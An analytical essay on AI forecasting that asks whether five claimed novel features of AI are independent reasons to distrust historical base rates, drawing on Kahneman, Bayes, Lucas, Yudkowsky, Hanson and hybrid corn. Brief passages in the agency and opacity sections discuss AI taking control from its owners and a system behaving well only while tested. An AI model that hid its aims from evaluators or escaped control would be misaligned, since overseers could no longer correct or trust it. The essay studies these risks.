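# Are the Claimed Novel Features of AI Separate Reasons to Distrust Base Rates?

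## Base rates and what counts as a reason to distrust one

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use the base rate as a starting point. For instance, a doctor reading a positive test result starts from the share of the population that has the disease (the "baseline" prevalence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*), then asks how much the result should change that estimate.

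Forecasters disagree about whether base rates are useful for predicting advanced AI. Some start from earlier technologies and expect AI to arrive and spread at roughly the same pace. Others expect AI to break with the past, and they tend to cite the same five features: recursive improvement, copyability, agency, opacity and the automation of invention. These may not be five separate reasons to distrust base rates, because a machine with general cognitive capability (the ability to do most of the mental work people do, across fields, at human level or above) might well have all five features. If so, a forecaster who counts each feature separately is counting one claim five times. How much that would matter depends on what a base rate is useful for and what it takes to overturn one.

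### Forecasting from the record

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. He asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the guesses ran from a year and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch. Fox recalled that about 40% of them never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He had known this when he wrote down his own guess of around two years. The team finished eight years later, and nobody ever taught from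 the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of forecasting used in that room. The inside view is forecasting from the causes at work in the particular case, such as the chapters written so far, the chapters left and the team's energy. The outside view is forecasting from the record of comparable cases. Kahneman gives the eight years no weight as evidence, since one accurate forecast could easily be a fluke.

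Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) makes a better, older and more general argument for the outside view. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather is good and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but it can be likely that at least one will happen. With ten independent hazards of 10% each, the chance of avoiding them all is about 35%. Planners consider the hazards they can think of and judge each one unlikely, but the completion times of past buildings also include delays that nobody thought to list.

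Kahneman and Tversky thought that some forecasts, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia, have little relevant data on similar cases, so an expert has to rely on the particulars. But in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo describe a strong tendency among decision makers to treat their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. Since people do this even with ordinary projects such as writing a textbook, someone's claim that a case is too unusual for base rates is by itself weak evidence that it is.

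Most forecasts need both a base rate and a judgment about the particular case, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine them. Suppose books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor's gut feeling is that a new one will sell 12,000. The editor thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Picking at random would get him 50%, so they rescale his accuracy to make chance 0 and perfection 1, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast goes 0.6 of the way from the average to his estimate, which is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. An editor who picks no better than chance should forecast 4,000 for every book of this type.

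For general AI, nobody knows what to put in place of that 0.6. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's judgment against, and that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

Arriving at the 4,000 also takes some judgment. The editor could compare the new book with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. A broad class gives solid statistics, but about books that may have little in common with this one, while a narrow class gives a closer comparison but may contain nothing quite like the new book. AI forecasters have a much wider choice of classes, and they disagree about which to use.

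### One update, in odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a forecast off its starting point. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

Write the same line for "not H", divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence. The right side is the odds before it, times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

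Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty past technologies of some kind caused a sharp break in economic growth. The prior odds that a new technology of that kind will cause one are then 1 to 19. A forecaster learns something about the new technology that is three times as probable if a break is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 19, and the probability is 3/22, or about 14%.

Suppose 20 of 400 such technologies cause a break, and the feature appears in 60% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 380. Then 88 technologies have the feature, and 12 of them cause a break, which is 14% again. The feature nearly triples the probability of a break from 5%, but the odds against one are still better than six to one.

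A feature of AI is a strong reason to distrust the base rate only if it was rare among the technologies that fitted the old pattern. If enthusiasts called most past technologies unprecedented, including those that had little effect, then their calling AI unprecedented has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move the forecast.

In this example the base rate served as the prior, but Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the two. A base rate is a kind of data, while a prior is whatever someone believed before the next piece of evidence, and it may already include a good deal of inside-view reasoning. A forecaster whose 5% already allows for AI's ability to speed up research can't then triple it for the same reason.

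### When the process changes

Base rates work well for next-day temperatures. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which the temperature fell outside weather forecasters' stated ranges about as often as the forecasters said it would. They attribute this to repetition, because forecasters see the same patterns of indicators many times and learn each time what followed. On most other questions, when people gave a range they were 98% sure of, the true answer typically fell outside it more than a quarter of the time.

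The weather forecaster's success depends on the assumption that the atmosphere keeps working as it did. Any base rate requires a similar assumption, because a past frequency describes some process and is a guide to the next case only while that process persists.

Economists ran into this in the 1970s. Their statistical models contained a trade-off, the Phillips curve, in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment and higher output, and some of them took it that a government could buy a permanent boom with permanent inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), showed why the trade-off would disappear when a government tried to use it. Each seller in his model sees the price of his own goods but not the general price level. When his price rises, he can't tell whether demand for his goods has gone up, in which case he should produce more, or whether all prices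 have, in which case he shouldn't. So he produces a bit more. Roughly,

output = trend + a × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

While average inflation holds steady, expected inflation is a constant, and a statistician who plots output against inflation will find a dependable line of slope *a*. Now the government raises average inflation by five points for good. Sellers learn to expect five points more, the bracket returns to its old value, and output gains nothing. (The slope shrinks as well if prices get more erratic, because sellers then put more of any change down to general inflation.)

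The statisticians had measured their line correctly, but it depended on what sellers expected, and the policy changed those expectations. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique. Lucas thought it matters only occasionally for short-term forecasting, a limit that people tend to forget. He also thought that a model's success at short-term forecasting was no evidence about how it would do under a new policy. Anyone using the critique against a base rate therefore has to name what the record depended on and give some reason to think it is changing.

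Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to do that for computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, every eighteen months in the version he uses. In 2001 Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all along the same smooth trend. Did it make sense to run the trend on past the point where minds with a billion times our computing power existed? Kurzweil replied that those minds were exactly what would keep the trend going. (Yudkowsky adds that this was an answer given on the spot and that Kurzweil may have changed his position since.)

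Yudkowsky objected that chips improve because engineers solve increasingly difficult problems, not simply because time passes. Intel kept adding researcher-hours, but every point on the historical chart came from engineers whose brains ran at the same speed, in 2010 as in 1970. If the researchers instead ran on the chips they designed, and the first doubling of chip speed took 18 months, they would then work twice as fast. The second doubling would take 9 months, the third 4.5, and the infinite series would add up to 36 months.

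He doesn't believe the 36-month figure, because physical limits would take effect and the curve might have a quite different shape even before then. He keeps a weaker claim, that chips would improve much faster than under the old trend. He argues that if difficulty rose just steeply enough to cancel out the faster researchers, human engineers should have made slower than exponential progress, and they didn't. The difficulty could still jump just as AIs take over the research, but nobody has a reason to expect that coincidence.

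Yudkowsky considers the objection that anyone can count transistors but nobody can measure "difficulty" or "knowledge", so some other invented curve might give a wholly different answer. He responds with an extreme case, in which minds running a million times faster than ours live through a year of thought in 31 seconds. It's hard to believe they would still need eighteen calendar months to produce their next generation of chips. This is enough to show that the calendar trend depends on who does the engineering, but it doesn't settle how much faster things would go, because chipmakers also wait for factories and experiments. Yudkowsky grants that fast thinkers would need fast tools and sensors too.

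Recent forecasts provide evidence on both sides. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. They gave the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%. Yet on the 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters failed to beat two crude algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The four AI misses shouldn't count as four separate errors, because better general-purpose models probably account for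 most of them.

### Undercutting and rebutting

"The record doesn't apply here" and "something else will happen" are different objections, and people often shift from one to the other. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the standard account of the difference. Defeasible reasoning supports its conclusion, but new information can overturn that conclusion even if the premises are still true. Forecasting from a base rate is an example: most As are Bs, this is an A, so (for now) this is a B.

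In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is a reason to stop relying on Herbert's report, but not a reason to think that all swans are white, because Herbert could be right by accident. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion itself is false, such as seeing a black swan after concluding that all swans are white.

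In forecasting, you undercut a base rate by giving a reason to think it doesn't apply, and you rebut it by giving a reason to expect a particular different outcome. If Fox had remembered that all the slow curriculum teams spent years waiting on a committee the ministry had since abolished, that would have undercut the base rate of seven to ten years without giving the team a new number. If the team had found a finished foreign textbook it could translate in six months, that would have rebutted the base rate. In reality, Fox had neither kind of reason. In the version that *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, he says he can't think of any relevant factor in the team's favour.

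Yudkowsky's argument about chips contains both an undercutting and a rebutting reason. Moore's law held while human engineers worked at a constant speed, which undercuts it as a guide to a world with faster engineers. The 36-month figure would rebut it, but Yudkowsky disowns that figure while still defending the direction of the change.

A rebuttal enters the calculation as a likelihood ratio, like the 3 in the example above, while an undercutting argument changes the prior. Say a forecaster takes 5% from the record, thinks there is a 30% chance that the process behind the record has changed, and would put the chance of a break at 20% if it has. The forecast is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. The undercutting argument supplies only the 30%, so the forecaster needs a separate basis for the 20%. If the forecaster's best guess for a changed world were 2%, the same argument would *lower* the forecast,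 to about 4%. Someone who hears that history is no guide to AI and concludes that something enormous is about to happen has skipped the step of estimating how likely a break is in a changed world.

### The five features

Recursive improvement means AI systems build better AI systems, so progress in AI leads to further progress. Copyability means whoever holds a trained system can run as many copies as the hardware allows, whereas a skilled person takes decades to raise and train. Agency means a system pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own means, whereas a tool does nothing until someone uses it. Opacity means developers can't tell why a system behaves as it does by inspecting it, because they trained it rather than writing it line by line. The automation of invention means machines take over the search for new ideas in every field, including fields unrelated to AI.

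Forecasters offer each of these as a reason to set the record aside, sometimes by undercutting it and sometimes by rebutting it, and the list is persuasive largely because it is long. Suppose each feature, taken alone, deserves the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example. If the five are separate pieces of evidence, the odds of 1 to 19 triple five times, to 243 to 19, and the forecast rises from 5% to about 93%. If they are one piece of evidence under five names, the forecast rises only to about 14%.

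## The five features and the past patterns each is said to break

People who forecast AI from the past use several patterns as base rates: new technologies spread slowly, output per person grows at a steady rate, new ideas take more and more effort to find, people control their tools, and societies survive their accidents and learn from them. A feature could break one of these patterns without breaking the others, so to tell how many separate reasons the five features contain, we need to know which patterns each one is said to break.

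Without general cognitive capability, most of the features reduce to a weaker form that older technologies shared. If the pattern a feature is said to break held for those technologies, the feature alone is poor evidence that the pattern will fail for AI.

### Recursive improvement

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

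People have since used the idea loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost all technology. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The claim that matters to a forecaster is about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or hardware.

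That would break the pattern of ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort. People have supplied that effort so far, and the number of people who can do research grows slowly. If AI systems supplied it, every improvement in AI would also enlarge the research effort, perhaps by enough to outpace the rising difficulty. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because the explosion may never come if the difficulty rises too fast or if the work has to wait for something that intelligence can't provide, such as computing power.

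Loops of this kind are old. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut very accurate screws, and accurate screws went into better lathes. Since the 1980s, chip engineers have described what a circuit should do and let software choose and place the logic gates. Faster chips ran better design software, which helped engineers make faster chips. This went on for decades without breaking the pattern, because Intel kept having to add researcher-hours.

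The pattern held because people still did some of the steps. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months, of which software accounts for 12 and engineers for 6. If the software became infinitely fast, each new chip would still take 6 months. The industry would speed up threefold once and then settle into a new steady pace. These figures are invented, but any human step that can't be hurried limits the speed-up in the same way. AI would still differ from past cases if it took over the human steps as well, including deciding what to build and working out why a design failed.

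That doesn't quite require general cognitive capability, since a system might be excellent at AI research and bad at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" from "broad" capabilities for this reason, and consider the case where AI gets rapidly better at the tasks of AI research without improving much at other valuable work. They roughly estimate that the loops aren't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. A loop confined to AI research would break the past pattern only in that field, and crop yields and drug discovery would follow their past trends until the gains spread to them.

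### The automation of invention

Good goes on to call the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people will ever need to make, so his passage is also an early statement of this feature. Economists arrived at a milder version of the idea by studying corn.

In the early twentieth century, breeders who fertilised corn plants with their own pollen for several generations got feeble lines, but when they crossed two unrelated feeble lines the offspring were vigorous, and sometimes better than anything farmers were growing. The seed was scarce and expensive, though, because it had to grow on one of the feeble parents. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, suggested crossing two crosses, so that the seed would grow on a vigorous plant. In his economics dissertation, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing".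 Jones had found a practical recipe for making better corn rather than a single better corn for everyone, and breeders had to apply the recipe separately in each region.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) applied the phrase to AI. They grouped deep learning with research tools such as the microscope, the telescope and the Oncomouse, a mouse genetically engineered for cancer research. Such tools change what researchers can attempt as well as how cheaply they work. The Oncomouse transformed parts of biomedicine but not fields such as aerospace, whereas deep learning might help in any field that has to classify or predict things. Their example was Atomwise, a startup that used neural networks to predict which molecules were worth testing as drugs. The claim was about pattern-finding software and did not depend on AI having general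 cognitive capability.

The patterns at stake are again the rising difficulty of ideas, this time in every field, and steady growth in output per person. The economist Robin Hanson described the recent record of growth in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology left much of a mark on the figures. (Over a longer stretch the record is less calm. For most of the past 7,000 years output doubled about every 900 years, and then, within a few centuries, it came to double about every 15.)

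Yet many new methods of invention were in use between 1950 and 2003. Farmers in the American South were still adopting hybrid corn. Large firms ran research laboratories, which had turned invention into a salaried job in the late nineteenth century. Scientists got digital computers, which Cockburn and colleagues themselves count among the tools that change how research works in many fields at once. Growth stayed steady throughout, and these methods may even have kept it steady while ideas were getting harder to find. If AI changes how people invent, that will therefore be a kind of event the base rate already includes.

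Recent economic work on AI fits this reading. Acharya, Shao and Xu found that firms that adopt AI later do more research and development and become more productive, enough to add about 1.5% to economy-wide productivity in a typical year after adoption. In *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) conclude that generative AI is an invention in the method of invention and that the gains will take a long time to arrive.

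The remaining difference is automation. A microscope shows a biologist things nobody has seen before, but the biologist decides where to point it and whether what it shows means anything. Jones's recipe still needed breeders in every region. A machine that chose the questions and judged the answers in fields as different as corn and aircraft engines would have no precedent. It would also be hard to tell apart from a machine with general cognitive capability. So this feature loses more than recursive improvement does when you take that capability away, because only a good research tool is left.

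### Copyability

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) is about copying people. Hanson supposed that scientists learn to model small pieces of the brain, scan a whole one, and run the model on a computer. The result, which he called an upload, would behave like the original person, and since it would be software, its owner could copy it. Each copy would have the original's training and could start work at once. He gave the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever a copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. Copies would keep being made until lawyers' wages fell to the least she would accept, and many of the world's contract lawyers would be copies of her.

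Hanson's rough estimate in the IEEE Spectrum essay is that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Factories could then produce highly trained labour, the one input to production that has always been scarce, in bulk. This would undermine the case for steady growth, which assumes that an economy runs short of workers because it can build more machines but can't quickly raise more people. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also by Hanson, models the difference by letting the number of machine workers rise as fast as the demand for labour while the human population grows at a fixed rate.

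His scenario has no recursive improvement. In 1994 he assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would prove very hard, and that people would copy brains because they couldn't understand them. He later argued that fast growth wouldn't depend on how quickly the machines got smarter, so long as they could do most important mental work as well as people.

Ordinary software is the obvious precedent, and Hanson drew the comparison himself. A developer pays a great deal to write the first copy, sells the rest above cost to recover the money, and worries about piracy. He expected the sellers of trained uploads to do the same. However, another copy of a lawyer does a lawyer's work, while another copy of a spreadsheet program is useful only if another person wants to use it, so demand for copies of the program soon runs out. Hardware also limits the copying of AI systems much more tightly than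 the copying of spreadsheet programs, which run on machines their users already own.

So as a threat to steady growth, copyability without general cognitive capability is just software, which was around for most of those unremarkable years from 1950 to 2003. (A system that could do only one well-paid job would fall in between.)

People also expect copyability to break the pattern of slow diffusion, because a supplier who can make unlimited copies overnight has no need to build up production. Here the corn records are a useful check. Griliches fitted the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed, P, with an S-shaped curve,

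P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where t is time, K is the ceiling the share finally reaches, b sets how steeply it climbs, and a sets when the climb begins. A region with b equal to 1 took four years to go from 12% to 88%. Iowa was about that fast, going from 6% of its acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Parts of Alabama didn't reach 10% until after 1948.

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, then found that the supply of seed did not set the steepness in most places after the first few years. Free and instant copying would therefore have done little to speed adoption after that. Hybrids yielded perhaps 15% to 20% more than the old varieties, which meant more extra bushels on good land, so farmers there switched sooner. Many farmers doubted that the new corn was any better, and almost nobody planted a whole farm with it the first time. Copyable AI would meet the same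 doubts, except where an AI worker fits into a job with so little rearrangement that a cautious employer can try it for an afternoon. Hanson, who expected far more dramatic effects than most economists, also expected labour markets to take time to absorb uploads, since people learn most of a job from their co-workers.

Copying does change accidents, whether or not the thing copied is intelligent. A brake flaw may affect only one car, but a flaw in a copied program is in every copy and can cause failures everywhere at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A supplier can often send out a repair just as widely, but in this case technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand.

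### Agency

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made the claim about agency in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The worry goes back at least to 1951, when Turing, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), expected machines to outstrip our "feeble powers" and, at some stage, to take control. Good saw the problem too. He said his machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

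The pattern this threatens is human control of tools. A hammer can hurt its owner, but it doesn't go anywhere at night.

However, people have always worked with things that aren't tools in this sense. A sheepdog chooses its own route around the flock, and a horse can bolt. Firms pursue goals that nobody inside them may fully share, and they find means their founders never thought of. The English crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade, and by 1765 the Company was collecting taxes in Bengal, backed by its own army. Parliament spent decades trying to control it, and the Crown took over its rule of India only in 1858. Even unintelligent software can escape its owner's control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet, and he couldn't call it back. A mistake in its design made it infect the same machines repeatedly until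 thousands of them ground to a halt.

Agency without general cognitive capability is thus familiar, and people have controlled agents much less reliably than tools. In the previous section's terms, agency undercuts a base rate drawn from tools, but it doesn't show that humans will lose control. It moves AI from the class of tools to a class of animals, employees and companies, which people have mostly managed to live with by using fences, wages, courts and competition.

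Some of those methods depend on the agents being human or made of humans. A firm's staff can refuse an order or talk to a newspaper, and a court can jail its director. Dogs can't plan far enough ahead to be a serious danger to humans. An agent that had no human staff and could out-plan its owners would fit neither case. Vinge's rabbit example illustrates this vividly, but rabbits are at our mercy because of the gap in ability, since both species have goals of their own.

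Hanson disagreed about which reference class to use. In the IEEE Spectrum essay he pointed out that short people don't plot against the tall, that people of all sorts trade with and marry one another, and that wars now happen between largely separate nations. He concluded that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. But he was thinking mainly of copied human brains. The record of human behaviour is a reasonable guide to those, but a much weaker one to systems that developers train from scratch, whose goals needn't resemble ours.

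### Opacity

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI developers don't understand how their own systems work. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and training produces a vast array of numbers. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

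Ethan Zuckerman makes a similar claim in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). He has a lot of sympathy for the view that AI will spread slowly, like electricity, but he objects to calling it a "normal" technology. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people asked about something else. Outsiders could suspect that the company had botched an instruction, and Grok gave a similar explanation, but they couldn't tell whether it was true. When Zuckerman learned to program more than forty years ago, the programmer made the mistakes and the computer did exactly what it was told.

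The pattern at risk is that societies learn safely from accidents, meaning that the accidents stay small enough to survive and somebody finds the cause. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and pumped the cabin pressure up and down until the metal cracked. The test revealed metal fatigue, which builders of later aircraft allowed for, but there is no obvious way to run a similar test on a chatbot.

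Medicine, however, has managed without knowing how some of its treatments work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how they work. When thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced the damage to the drug by asking mothers what they had taken, decades before anyone understood the chemistry. Doctors learn from such accidents by counting outcomes, which works but is slower and crueller than testing a fuselage in a water tank.

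"Unprecedented" is too strong a word for opacity alone. Amodei's footnote to the passage on growing lists precedents, including economies and the development of the human brain, which people understand in principle but not in detail. Those aren't straightforwardly technologies, but hybrid corn is, and it is also grown. Breeders chose the best crosses by planting them and seeing how they did, and geneticists still haven't settled why crossing weak lines produces strong plants.

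Trials work on aspirin because a pill can't notice that it is in a trial, but an AI system that could notice might behave well only until the trial ended. Amodei compares testing for deception by watching behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. This difficulty arises only if a system has aims and is clever enough to hide them, which opacity alone doesn't imply. For a merely opaque system, the closest thing to a new problem is the breadth of its uses. A drug company tests a pill for one disease at a few doses, while a chatbot's users can ask it for anything, and Amodei points out that the only way to discover a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) is to stumble on one that works.

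Opacity is also the one feature that developers are actively trying to remove. Amodei described work that had found more than 30 million concepts, out of perhaps a billion, inside one mid-sized commercial model. He said he would bet strongly that even very advanced systems could be reliably diagnosed within five to ten years. If he is right, AI could lose its opacity while keeping its general cognitive capability.

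Opacity supports one of the old patterns, the slow spread of new technologies. Amodei mentions that some lenders can't use AI in mortgage assessments because the law requires them to explain their decisions, and that users in other high-stakes settings hold back because they can't put limits on a system's mistakes. A technology that its buyers can't inspect will probably spread more slowly, so opacity is evidence against AI sweeping through the economy.

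### Which feature bears on which pattern

In the table, "against" marks a reason to expect the pattern to fail, "for" marks a reason to expect it to hold, and a dash means no direct bearing.

| | Slow diffusion | Steady growth per person | Ideas getting harder to find | Human control of tools | Learning safely from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recursive improvement** | – | Against, if the gains spread beyond AI research | Against, within AI research | – | Weakly against: lessons go out of date sooner |
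| **Automation of invention** | Weakly against: local versions arrive sooner | Against | Against, in every field it reaches | – | – |
| **Copyability** | Weakly against: supply stops being a limit | Against, if copies can do people's jobs | Against, if copies can do research | Weakly against: copies are hard to recall | Mixed: faults and repairs both reach every copy |
| **Agency** | – | Only by making copies more useful | Only by making copies more useful | Against | Against, if the system can hide its faults |
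| **Opacity** | For: buyers and regulators hold back | – | – | Against: owners can't check its aims | Against, mainly in a system with aims |

The entries are judgments, and someone could fairly dispute several of them. Agency probably deserves more credit under growth, because a million copied workers would add little labour if each needed a human's instructions at every step. But this makes agency part of the reason copyability threatens the pattern of steady growth, so a forecaster who assumes the copies can do whole jobs has already counted it.

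The forecaster who started with odds of 1 to 19 on a sharp break in growth tripled them for each of the five features and ended at 93%. Agency and opacity have no separate bearing on growth, so each should have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this forecast. Tripling the odds for only the other three features gives 27 to 19, or 59%. The remaining 34 points came from agency and opacity, which belong to a different forecast. The forecaster can drop those two features without deciding how the other three depend on one another.

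By the same reasoning, double counting can happen only when two features bear on the same pattern. Opacity has no bearing on a growth forecast, so including it there is a mistake, but not double counting. Recursive improvement, copyability and the automation of invention all bear on "ideas getting harder to find" in the same way, because each increases research effort without increasing the number of human researchers. A forecaster who starts from an estimate of the total research that AI systems will do, and then adds something extra because the systems are copyable, has counted the copies twice.

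Two features can also affect the same pattern in different ways, and then both deserve some weight. Hybrid corn spread to the South late because breeders took until the mid-1940s to produce good varieties for the region, and it spread gradually because farmers there stood to gain less. Automated invention would shorten the wait for a suitable variety, which would change a in the equation. It would have much less effect on b, the steepness of the adoption curve, which depended on what farmers thought the seed was worth.

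Agency and opacity both bear on control and accidents. If a system is opaque but has no aims, people can learn about it as they learned about aspirin. If it has aims that its owners can read, they can stop it before it does much harm, or at least know that they should. Much of the case for a break with the past depends on a system having both features and being capable enough to exploit the combination. Since most of the danger comes from the two together, it would be wrong to triple the odds once for agency and again for opacity.

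## The argument that the five features are one claim

A forecaster who gives five reasons for distrusting a base rate may have fewer than five separate reasons, because reasons can depend on one another. They can do so in four ways, which differ in what happens to one reason if another turns out to be false.

### Four kinds of dependence

Two reasons may be the same statement in different words, such as "AI will take over the work of AI researchers" and "AI will automate invention in machine learning." If one is false, so is the other, and a forecaster who has adjusted for one has no reason to adjust again for the other. Near-synonyms need more care, because one may be true when the other is false. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, calls it "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain once AI can do everything a human can do, but better. But some people might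 still pay extra for a human nurse, so some jobs could remain.

A common cause may make both reasons true. If AI systems became good at designing drugs, you would raise your estimate of how well they could design other AI systems, because both jobs require reading the literature, forming a hypothesis and planning an experiment. If they failed at designing drugs, you would lower it. But if you already knew how good a system was at those general skills, you would learn little more about its ability to design AI systems from how well it designed drugs.

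One reason may lead to the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two the automated "workforce" of each leading AI lab will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. In this forecast, copyability speeds up recursive improvement. Recursive improvement depends on copyability much more than the reverse. If copies were very expensive, recursive improvement would slow down, but if AI research stalled, the labs could still copy the systems they had.

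Finally, a forecaster may believe two largely unrelated reasons on the same evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Someone might cite this as evidence of recursive improvement and also as evidence that AI will automate invention. If most of the extra code turned out to be worth little, both reasons would lose support, though either could still be true.

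The features can also rest on the same untested assumption. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes a pervasive one, that success on AI benchmarks reflects a single underlying trait called intelligence. A forecaster who infers from test scores both that AI will be good at research and that it will be good at pursuing goals relies on that assumption twice.

Older forecasts have the same weakness. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of acceleration and applied it to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil later reached a similar conclusion from computer chips. Both forecasts assume that exponential growth will continue, so coal and chips are not two separate pieces of evidence.

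### The one-claim argument

The argument that the five features are really one claim goes like this:

1. Every base rate about technology comes from a period in which human minds of constant ability did all the inventing and deciding.
2. Without general cognitive capability, each of the five features has precedents.
3. With general cognitive capability, most of the features follow.
4. So the list adds little to the single claim that machines will have general cognitive capability.

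*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, compresses the argument into a contrast: every earlier technology complemented human cognition, and AI emulates it.

The argument doesn't favour either side. Someone confident that machines will have general cognitive capability still has a powerful reason to distrust base rates, while someone who doubts it can set aside most of the list at once. The argument matters most to people in between, who find each reason fairly weak but feel that so many of them must together justify some distrust. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed a list of arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from other technologies and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Several such arguments could add up to a strong case if they were separate.

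### Constant brains

The first premise comes from Yudkowsky, who observes that "essentially constant human brain architectures" have produced all the technological progress in known history. The first farmers and the engineers at Intel had brains of about 1,250 cubic centimetres, wired in much the same way. Any evolution over the past ten thousand years was far too small to change that. We therefore can't learn directly from the history of technology what happens when the inventors' minds change.

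To get some idea, Yudkowsky looks outside that history. A mutation that makes an animal 3% fitter takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. He counts two enormous past increases in the rate at which complex order appeared on Earth, one when life began and one when human designers took over from natural selection. But there are only two, he picked them knowing how they turned out, and we can't infer from them how large a third would be.

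Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that biology sets the level of human ability. They argue that people are capable because they have mastered their tools, and that better tools keep raising what people can do. If they are right, the record contains huge changes in ability, since an astronomer with a computer can solve problems that no astronomer could solve in 1800. This is a good objection to "minds of constant ability" but not to "constant brains", because people used all of those tools with the same kind of brain and decided what the tools were for.

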